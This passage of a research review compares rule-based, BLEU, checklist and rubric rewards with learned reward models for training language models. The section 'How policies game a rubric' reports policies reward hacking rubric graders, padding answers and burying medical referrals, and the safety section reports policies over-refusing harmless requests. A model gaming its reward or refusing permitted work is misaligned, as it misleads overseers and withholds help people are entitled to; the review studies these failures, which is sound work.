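Kim and Seo repeated the training on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions with its own SFT model, and removed the parts of the rule one after another. They added two tests with more constrained answers. SuperNI measures word overlap with reference answers on 119 unfamiliar tasks, and FactScore splits an answer into single claims and measures the percentage supported by a reference source. The last column shows the percentage of sentences that GPT-4 considered relevant to the question.

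| Reward | AlpacaEval | SuperNI | FactScore | Relevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 23.2% | 34.9 | 38.4 | 88.2% |
| Length | 24.1% | 7.4 | 33.9 | 64.5% |
| Length × repetition | 41.6% | 13.1 | 32.4 | 81.3% |
| Length × repetition × relevance | 41.5% | 22.6 | 33.3 | 84.8% |
| Full rule | 37.2% | 34.9 | 36.8 | 86.4% |
| UltraRM-13B | 34.1% | 28.8 | 33.6 | 85.1% |

Length and the repetition penalty account for the whole gain in win rate. Adding relevance doesn't change the win rate, and treating closed questions separately lowers it by four points. A formula that amounts to counting distinct trigrams beat UltraRM by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval.

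This result seems to conflict with the HH-RLHF correlations, where length and repetition together did not track the gold model until relevance was added. The prompts, the starting model and the evaluator all changed between the two experiments, so either might be the exception. StarlingRM-34B may also penalize irrelevant text that AlpacaEval's judge does not.

On SuperNI, the later parts of the rule prevented an alignment tax, which is a loss of other abilities during preference training. Training on the full rule kept the SFT model's score of 34.9, whereas training on length and repetition alone cut it to 13.1. In the revised paper, a policy trained directly on StarlingRM-34B fell to 17.3.

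Some of this tax is an artefact of the scoring. SuperNI uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, in order, and lowers the score for extra words. If the reference is "yes" and a policy writes a ten-word sentence containing "yes", the answer scores 0.18 out of 1 even though it is correct. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which went through full-scale RLHF on 1.4 million human comparisons, scores only 7.7 on SuperNI, well below the little AlpacaFarm SFT model. A policy's SuperNI score can therefore fall because its answers have become wordier, even if they are just as often correct. FactScore, which does not compare wording with a reference, changed much less.

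Nor does the rule keep SuperNI intact everywhere. Kim and Seo also applied it to three stronger chat models:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, before and after | SuperNI, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 73.7% → 79.1% | 34.3 → 25.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 80.2% → 85.1% | 36.0 → 17.4 |
| Mistral-7B SFT | 75.3% → 77.3% | 22.4 → 15.7 |

Win rates rose by two to five points in all three cases, and SuperNI scores fell by a quarter to a half. The gains are smaller than on AlpacaFarm, as one would expect if the rule mainly fixes answers that are too short. Mistral-7B trained with the rule still scored well below Zephyr, which was trained on 62,000 GPT-4 comparisons and scores 87.8% on AlpacaEval.

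### The same rule as a classifier

The rule is poor at picking the better of two given answers. In the revised paper, it scored 59.5% on the original RewardBench, while StarlingRM-34B scored 85.1%. Its margin over the 50% expected from chance was therefore 9.5 points, about 27% of StarlingRM-34B's 35.1. When closed questions were not treated separately, the rule scored 45.4%, which is worse than guessing.

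The low score is not surprising. In some RewardBench pairs the better answer is a short refusal, and a count of distinct trigrams will usually be higher for the long harmful answer. In other pairs the two answers are pieces of code that differ by a single bug. Kim and Seo acknowledge that their rule cannot recognise harmful content or check facts.

Relevance alone also predicts human labels badly. Contriever agreed with the annotators on 54.0% of HH-RLHF pairs, against 70.8% for UltraRM, so its margin above chance was 0.19 of UltraRM's. (UltraRM had trained on that dataset, which inflates its score.) Contriever did far better on a test by Kim and Seo, who wrote 530 requests for information about obscure subjects, each paired with a short true statement about the subject and a long passage about something else. Contriever chose the relevant answer every time, while four reward models chose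 it between 45.1% and 59.8% of the time. The test is artificial, and few real answers are so completely off topic, but it shows that a reward model can reach 70% on human labels without reliably distinguishing relevant answers from irrelevant ones.

So a rule with about a quarter of the gold model's advantage in classification raised the gold model's score almost continuously when used as the reward. This fits *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, in which Kim, Kang and colleagues report a weak link between benchmark scores and policy performance.

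### Is the rule really free of preference data?

Kim and Seo call the approach preference-free, and it is true that no one fits the rule to preference pairs. But preferences, human or otherwise, can get in by several other routes:

- The SFT model in the HH-RLHF experiments learned from about 161,000 chosen answers. Human choices had already decided which half of each pair the model would imitate.
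- Closed questions need reference answers. For HH-RLHF, these presumably come from the chosen answers as well.
- GPT-4, itself a product of RLHF, decided which questions were open-ended. The authors agreed with 83% of its decisions in a sample of 100.
- Contriever is a trained network, although its training involved no human labels.
- The gold model, trained on GPT-4's preferences, showed which combinations of parts worked.

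The GPT-4 labels matter least. Replacing them with labels from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model trained to imitate GPT-4's decisions raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 37.2% to 38.4% and lowered the SuperNI score from 34.9 to 31.2. Random labels gave 34.8% on AlpacaEval and 28.4 on SuperNI, about the same as UltraRM.

The choice of parts is harder to dismiss, because small changes to the rule have large effects. When Kim and Seo replaced Contriever's dot product with cosine similarity, a standard variation that divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, the AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 37.2% to 17.1%, below that of the SFT model. The idea of relevance doesn't determine which version to use. Someone has to try both and see which policy a judge prefers, and the result is preference information, even if only a few bits.

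The chosen answers cannot explain the whole result. Every policy in the HH-RLHF comparison started from the same SFT model, so the chosen answers helped the learned reward models' policies as much as the rule's. On AlpacaFarm, the formula with only length and repetition used no reference answers, question labels or retriever, and had the highest win rate. The rule never uses the rejected answers or any record of how they differed from the chosen ones. That contrast is the only thing a preference pair adds to an ordinary example answer, and on these benchmarks policies trained without it did about as well.

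## Can word overlap with a reference answer replace a reward model?

Kim and Seo's rule compared answers with a reference only on closed questions, and it needed a trained search model to do so. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison on every kind of question, using BLEU, a formula from 2002 designed to grade machine translations. BLEU counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference and ignores meaning.

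### How BLEU scores an answer

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU computes a precision p_n, the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as many times as the reference contains it, so repeating a matching phrase doesn't help. The score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty, BP, equals 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the answer and r the length of the reference. Without it, a short fragment copied from the reference would get a perfect score. With several references, BLEU counts a match with any of them and sets r to the length of the one closest in length to the answer.

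Suppose the reference is "water boils at 100 degrees celsius at sea level". Three possible answers score as follows:

| Answer | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water boils at 100 degrees at sea level | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| water boils at 90 degrees celsius at sea level | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| at sea level its boiling point is 100 degrees celsius | 6/10 | 4/9 | 2/8 | 0/7 | 1 | 0 |

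The second answer scores almost as high as the first, even though it is false. The third is correct but scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Chang and colleagues used a smoothed version of BLEU that avoids exact zeros, but the correct paraphrase still scores well below the near-copy with the wrong number.

### Agreement with human votes

Chang and colleagues tested how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was also the one people preferred, using about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The dataset has no reference answers, so they had several language models write some. They compared BLEU with two Skywork reward models, of 8 and 27 billion parameters. The last column of the table shows BLEU's above-chance agreement with human preferences as a share of the larger model's.

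| Rule or model | Agreement with voters | Share above chance |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% | 0.39 |
| Longer answer | 65.1% | 0.55 |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% | 0.71 |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% | about 0.8 |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% | 0.88 |
| 8B reward model | 76.7% | 0.97 |
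| 27B reward model | 77.6% | 1 |

The paper reports 75.6% for the 27B model in the introduction and 77.6% in the section that describes the experiment. The table uses 77.6%, but BLEU's share would be 0.95 if it used 75.6%. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the data barely separate BLEU with five references from the 8B reward model.

This matches the labels much more closely than length or Kim and Seo's rule did, but most of the match depends on who wrote the references. Every BLEU row uses the same formula. With references from a half-billion-parameter model, it does worse than always choosing the longer answer, and with references from Claude it gains more than 11 points.

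A strong model doesn't necessarily write good references for BLEU, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on Chatbot Arena at the time, but its references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared (Claude's were 1.6 times as long). Across reference models, BLEU agreed with voters less as this difference in length grew (a correlation of −0.78). Chang and colleagues suspect that in long texts the unmatched phrases obscure the informative ones.

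In one of their examples, the prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The preferred answer scored higher because it shared the two language headings and the figure 6.1 with the reference. BLEU can therefore reward correct facts and formatting without checking for either, because the reference already contains them.

On a larger set of 18,219 pairs, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct solutions can share few phrases. Chang and colleagues dropped every prompt that any reference model refused to answer from the 900-pair sample, so the 74.2% is weak evidence about votes on whether a model should have refused.

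### Training on BLEU

The policy comparison used GRPO to train three models, with either BLEU or the 8B reward model as the reward. The two Qwen models had no official chat training, and Llama-3.1-8B went through SFT first. The prompts were 5,000 "hard" ones from a pool of 50,000, on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU. People wrote 45% of the pool's reference answers, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

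| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO on random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO on BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO on the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| SFT on the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT on the references, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU achieved 89% of the reward model's gain on the larger Qwen model and 61% on the smaller one. On Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model, but neither improved it much.

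Random rewards are an important control because they have improved some Qwen models on mathematics. Here they raised the 7B model's score by one point and lowered the 3B model's by four, so BLEU's gains must come from the content of its scores.

The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In a smaller run on the 7B model with 1,000 prompts, BLEU reached an average of 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with a random selection and 33.4 with the easiest, which is below the starting model's average. The reward model reached 44.1 with the same hardest prompts. When Chang and colleagues used the reward model's scores instead of BLEU to select 5,000 hard prompts, the reward model's result on the 7B model hardly changed (45.8).

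In the last row of the main table, SFT on the same references, for as many steps as GRPO, matched GRPO with the reward model on the 7B Qwen model and beat GRPO with either reward on the 3B one. Chang and colleagues caution that SFT and GRPO optimise so differently that no comparison between them is strictly fair. Still, training a policy to imitate the references worked about as well as rewarding it for overlapping with them. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for a reward based on the probability a model assigns to the reference answer. On open-ended tasks, models trained with this reward predicted reference answers about as well as models trained by SFT.

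### Human raters and fact checks

Two co-authors compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained 7B policies on 120 prompts, without knowing which was which. One judged the BLEU policy's answer better or tied on 67.5% of prompts. The other did so on 52.5%, and preferred the reward-model policy's answer on the remaining 47.5%. Agreement between the two was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The test can rule out a large loss of quality, but it has too few prompts and raters to establish that the policies are equally good.

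The factuality results favour BLEU a little more. Chang and colleagues used VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into single claims and checks each against web search results. Its score combines the proportion and the number of claims that the search results support.

| Question set | SFT, one pass | GRPO on the reward model | GRPO on BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
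| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

On all three sets, the BLEU policy also had the highest proportion of supported claims. This may be because BLEU rewards answers that contain the names and numbers in the reference, whereas a reward model's assessment of facts depends on what it learned in training. Each set has only 100 to 200 questions, and VeriScore doesn't measure whether an answer addresses the question.

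The two policies also wrote differently. The reward-model policy used markdown formatting in 91% of its answers and the BLEU policy in 71%. The BLEU policy opened 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", which appears in under 1% of the training references, so copying them can't explain the difference. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a latent tendency in the Qwen model.

### Do other experiments find the same?

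Later results are less favorable to BLEU. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts. They took reference answers from GPT-4o-mini and used a newer Skywork reward model for comparison. The table gives averages over five benchmarks of open-ended instruction following.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.6 | 9.6 |
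| GRPO on random rewards | 12.6 | 11.0 |
| GRPO on BLEU | 31.6 | 23.8 |
| SFT on the references | 36.3 | 26.7 |
| GRPO on the reward model | 37.3 | 28.8 |
| GRPO on keywords and style | 39.8 | 31.1 |

Without the selection of hard prompts, BLEU achieved about three quarters of the reward model's gain on both models and fell short of plain SFT. It is a decent reward in this setting, but not as good as the reward model.

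The last row shows Jiang and colleagues' own rule. A language model first picks out keywords that make up about 15% of the reference, grouped by the point they belong to. The content reward measures how much of the keyword sequence appears in the answer in the right order. Short programs provide a second reward by checking the answer for features of the reference, such as its length and formatting.

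The ablations on the 3B model help show what the references contribute. With only the style checks, which reward matching the reference's length and formatting, the average was 18.1, or 44% of the reward model's gain. Replacing the chosen keywords with random words from the reference still gave 27.0, or 91% of the gain. But when the content reward counted matching keywords and ignored their order, the average fell to 17.8, because the policy wrote extremely long answers to cover as many keywords as possible.

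Worse references can remove the benefit altogether. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) took its references from Reddit answers, web documents and outputs of an older OpenAI model. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, already had full chat training and averaged 3.59 out of 5 from a GPT-4 judge. Training on ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure behind SuperNI scores, lowered this average to 3.37, while training on a learned reward model raised it to 3.99. SFT on the same references lowered the score to 2.59, which suggests the references were worse than what the model could already write.

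Human raters ranked the policies differently. Four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 prompts and gave the ROUGE-L policy 3.31, the starting model 3.21 and the reward-model policy only 2.55. The reward-model policy averaged 710 words per answer, compared with 194 for the starting model, and the raters disliked the padding. By their ratings, word overlap was the better reward even with poor references, though it hardly improved on the starting model.

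### Where the information comes from

BLEU is a simple formula, but the reward also includes a reference answer for every prompt. Whoever writes a good reference has to decide which facts to include, how much detail to give, how to order the material and when to use a list. BLEU rewards the policy for producing similar text, whatever the reasons behind it. When a model such as Claude or GPT-4o writes the reference, those decisions partly reflect that model's own preference training. Human preferences can therefore reach the policy even if it is never trained on preference pairs.

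A close match between BLEU and a reward model is poor evidence that preference pairs contain only a simple signal. It shows that a developer can get much of the same information cheaply from reference answers. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) paid about $40 for 60,000 reference answers from DeepSeek-V3.

Their experiment separates what a policy can learn by imitating references from what a reward adds afterwards. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the references with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then sampled five answers per prompt from that model, used different scorers to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

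| | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| DPO with a reward model, no SFT on references | 49.2 | 40.4 |
| SFT on references | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 |
| then DPO with a reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 |
| then DPO with the policy as judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| then DPO with the policy as judge, shown the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 |

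Training a model only to imitate the reference answers worked better than training the original model with ArmoRM, a strong open reward model. But when training continued from the imitation-trained model, rewarding word overlap (ROUGE) added only an eighth as much as ArmoRM on AlpacaEval and 60% as much on Arena-Hard. The proportions were similar for a second model, from the Qwen family. ArmoRM evidently captures differences between good answers that ROUGE misses, at least according to the benchmarks' LLM judges.

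The references still contained more information than ROUGE could extract. When Shi and colleagues showed them to the SFT-trained policy and asked it to judge its own answers, it did as well as ArmoRM. The results here also depended on which model wrote the references. With references from GPT-4o-mini, the same procedure scored 44.4 on AlpacaEval instead of 73.1, though the Arena-Hard score hardly changed.

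BLEU works well as a reward only if the references resemble something the policy can write, so references from a stronger model don't always make a better reward. In the 1,000-prompt runs of Chang and colleagues, the policy trained with references from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored almost as well as the one trained with Claude's (41.9 against 42.4). The policy trained with Gemini's scored 34.6, virtually no improvement. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512 during training, so BLEU penalized even its longest answers for being too short.

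### When a specialised metric beats a general judge

BLEU is one of many metrics that researchers built to evaluate text before reward models became common. Gehrmann argues that research on evaluation metrics and research on reward models address the same problem but largely ignore each other, and that fewer than 10% of citations cross between the two fields. Two small experiments illustrate what each field could learn from the other.

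The first used hard translation pairs from a multilingual benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that human evaluators rated higher. CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, scored 86% on English-to-Chinese pairs and 68% on English-to-German, while GPT-4o scored 80% and 61%. CometKiwi did much worse on translations into English. It scored 59% from both German and Chinese, while GPT-4o scored 71% from German and 77% from Chinese.

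In the second experiment, language models judged whether news articles supported their summaries, on 7,793 examples with human labels. A model fine-tuned for this task in 2023 correlated at 0.59 with the human judgements. None of the general models that Gehrmann prompted, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, exceeded 0.50. Quirks in the labels may explain some of the gap, since the fine-tuned model had been trained on the same kind of annotation. GPT-5 and Gemini agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while the human raters agreed on only 73%.

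Both specialised metrics are trained networks, so their success is evidence for suitable training data rather than for simple rules. Gehrmann's survey of the field, which is more relevant to BLEU, finds that reference-free metrics have improved a great deal but still do worse than reference-based ones. Reward models normally have to score answers without a reference.

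## What do explicit rules and checklists recover for safety and instruction following?

A reference answer conveys its writer's preferences only by example. A developer can also write the preferences down and have a language model check each answer against them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this for safety. The rules concern the content of an answer, such as whether it refuses the request or gives instructions for a crime, which a word count doesn't measure.

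### How OpenAI's rules become a reward

The method starts from a written policy that sorts requests into three types. If a user asks for criminal advice, the model should give a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. If a user talks of harming themselves, the model should give a soft refusal, acknowledging their feelings and encouraging them to seek help without giving any methods. The model should comply with a harmless request, even if it mentions a dangerous topic.

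The policy becomes a reward in five steps:

1. Researchers break the policy into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology.
2. An LLM grader reads the request and the answer and estimates the probability that each relevant proposition is true.
3. Rules combine these probabilities into five classes, ranging from ideal to disallowed.
4. A linear formula gives each proposition and class a weight. It has 18 to 23 inputs, depending on the type of request.
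5. The result is added to the score of a reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness.

For a prompt x and an answer y, the total reward is

R_total(x, y) = R_helpful(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

where φᵢ is one of the grader's probabilities and wᵢ is its weight. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers per prompt whose ranking followed from the policy. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and an answer that complied. The loss for each pair is max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)), which reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. About 300 prompts per request type were enough, and the fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

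Suppose a user asks for an email that tricks people into giving away their bank passwords. Answer A is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Answer B is a polished scam email. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | +0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| States that it can't comply | +1.0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Criticises the user | −1.0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
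| Contains disallowed content | −2.0 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Score from the rules | | 1.44 | −1.91 |
| Score from the helpfulness model | | 0.30 | 2.10 |
| Total reward | | 1.74 | 0.19 |

The helpfulness model alone would score the scam email 1.8 higher than the refusal. With the rules added, the refusal scores 1.55 higher, so this pair adds nothing to the loss. If the user had asked how to kill a Python process, the weights for compliance would apply, and the same polite refusal would score badly.

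The weights are fitted to ranked answers, so this reward isn't strictly a heuristic one as defined earlier. But the fitting adds little. Mu and colleagues also set evenly spaced weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for a disallowed one. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, policies trained with these weights scored about 93, compared with 94 for fitted weights and 90 for no rules.

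### Rules against human safety labels

The baseline used human labels for the same kind of prompts. Annotators who knew the policy rated four answers per prompt from 1 to 7, and OpenAI added the comparisons to the reward model's training data. The table gives the results for models comparable in size to GPT-4. Researchers judged the answers without knowing which model had written each one. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns.

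| Policy trained with | Answers that were not unsafe | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness data and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness data and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Human labels produced the safest policy, but it refused 15% of harmless requests, including one about stealing a base in baseball. The rules produced a slightly less safe policy that almost never refused harmless requests. Its F1 lead over the helpfulness-only policy is within the margin of error, because the helpfulness-only policy was already fairly safe on this test. The difference between the two is clearer on a harder set of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where an automatic check rated 69% of the helpfulness-only policy's answers as not unsafe, compared with 96% for the rules and almost 100% for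 the human labels.

The baseline's over-refusals may be due more to the choice of answers than to the annotators. The first policy trained on the human labels refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their badly rated answers, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing them was wrong. The researchers inserted a refusal by hand for each harmless prompt and retrained, and the table shows this corrected version. Better-balanced data might have narrowed the gap further.

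In these experiments the rules supplement a learned reward. When Mu and colleagues removed the helpfulness model's score from the safety prompts, a smaller policy's F1 fell from 94.1 to 92.7, and the helpfulness model still scored every other prompt. The policies had also been trained with SFT on the synthetic ideal answers. Training on the helpfulness reward alone gave an F1 of 92.3 after that SFT, compared with 89.9 without the ideal answers. So the example answers account for perhaps half of the improvement, though the standard errors are about one point.

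### The rules and the labels share a source

The annotators had instructions to give a perfect refusal a 7 and disallowed content a 1, so their ratings and the rules expressed the same policy. The evaluators judged the results by that policy too. Because the rules did as well as the labels, the result shows that a written rule can recover a policy its writers already had in mind. It is weak evidence about preference data from people who simply picked the answer they liked.

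The labels contain some things the policy leaves out. In one of OpenAI's experiments, when users were at risk of self-harm, some annotators favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. A written rule leaves out this kind of habit, along with any good judgement its writers didn't put into words. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay.

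### Checklists for following instructions

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had a language model write a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions. The model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received answers of varying quality from smaller models, then listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight. For "Translate to Spanish", two of the items are whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate.

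The same 72-billion-parameter model then scored two answers per instruction on every item, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. If a program could check an item, such as whether a word appears, they included the program's result in the average. The answer with the higher weighted score became the chosen answer. The researchers then used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 40% of pairs that differed most on some item.

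The baselines changed only the method for picking the chosen answer. The first two benchmarks in the table test whether answers meet explicit constraints, and the other two test general chat.

| Chosen answer picked by | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
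| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge without checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The claim in the paper's title holds for constraints but not for general chat, where Skywork did better on both benchmarks. On a third constraint benchmark, IFEval, the checklist raised the average score from 77.3 to 78.6, while every other source of preferences lowered it. The checklist helped most with constraints on content, such as a request to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. The share of answers that met these constraints rose from 60.0% to 66.4% with the checklist and fell to 52.8% with Skywork.

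The 72B judge made the policy slightly worse without a checklist and better with one, so the gain depends on what the checklist adds to the instruction, not just on the judge's size. Checklists written from the instruction alone, without the sample answers, reached only 72.8 on FollowBench.

The checklist score is a less accurate classifier than Skywork. On RewardBench's harder chat pairs, it picks the better answer 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for Skywork, so it recovers 0.77 of Skywork's advantage over guessing. On the safety pairs, it recovers 0.50 of that advantage. A checklist derived from a harmful request naturally favours the answer that fulfils the request, and Viswanathan and colleagues don't offer the method as a substitute for safety training.

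### Rubrics for medicine and science

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) used rubrics, or weighted checklists, as the reward in GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. A stronger model turned each reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria, labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. GPT-4o-mini then graded the policy's answers, either by checking each criterion separately and having a formula compute the weighted sum, or by reading the whole rubric and giving a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked slightly better.

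One experiment trained on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, made without the reference | 32.0% |
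| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, made from the reference | 35.9% |

None of these baselines is a reward model trained on human preferences, so the experiment can't show that a rubric could replace one. HealthBench grades by rubric, which favours policies trained with rubrics. But scores also rose on multiple-choice science questions, which are graded without a rubric.

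Much of the information in a rubric comes from the reference answer, so the rubric can be partly an answer key. One sample question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, and an essential criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 mEq. When Gunjal and colleagues applied the same four general criteria to every prompt (correct, complete, concise and useful), the policy did worse than with rubrics written for each question.

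### How policies game a rubric

A policy can earn a high rubric score by exploiting the grader's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then had three stronger models check its decisions. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. A typical mistake was to credit an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

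A better grader helps, but it isn't enough if the rubric omits something important. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, judges given the rubric preferred the trained medical policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers were 1.1 points more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate and 2.9 points less concise. But overall quality fell less than half as much as after training with GPT-4o-mini.

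Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could mislead or ramble. Their evidence for this explanation is correlational.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether the damage instead comes from adding up the scores for each criterion. When scores are summed, a policy can make up for a missed emergency referral with several easy points about hydration and rest. To measure this, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

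They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the user.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
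| Sum of all criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the sum wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Shorter answers barely helped, while changing how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the loss. But every trained policy in the table still scored well below the untrained model, so the sum is only part of the problem. The scores come from an LLM judge, not clinicians.

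The same kind of reward worked well in creative and other writing tasks, where two judges without rubrics preferred the trained policy in nearly every comparison. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not settle why. Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly drops some criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs exploitable criteria before training begins.

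### The grader's own judgement

Anyone can read these rules, but applying them accurately takes a large trained model. OpenAI's GPT-4-sized grader averaged 94% accuracy across all propositions. A model trained with about 0.5% as much computation averaged 75%, and the smallest one tested averaged 44%, worse than a coin flip. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. The GPT-4-sized grader was least accurate, at 83%, in judging whether an answer was complete and accurate, which is most of what a reward model has to learn. Its accuracy for threatening language was 99.6%.

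Any preferences the grader has also enter the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by adding a known bias to a rubric grader. Training with the ordinary grader raised a Qwen3-4B policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the grader also gave a bonus if the policy praised its own answer, the score fell to 36.1. The experiment shows how much harm a bias can do, but it doesn't measure how biased real graders are, because the researchers chose the bias and its size.

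A grader can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared the written critiques of LLM judges with those of human annotators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's critique was flawed in 34% of the cases where it picked the right answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 26%. Breaking a judgement into criteria makes such errors easier to find, but the criteria alone don't show how the grader will apply them.

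Some later systems depend explicitly on learned judgement. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) follows OpenAI's approach, but uses Qwen-3-Guard, a safety classification model, to judge safety and over-refusal.

### How much human labelling each method needs

| Method | Human labels | Other human input |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's human safety baseline | About 27,000 rated answers | Policy, ideal answers, helpfulness comparisons |
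| OpenAI's rules | 518 labelled answers | Policy, propositions, helpfulness comparisons |
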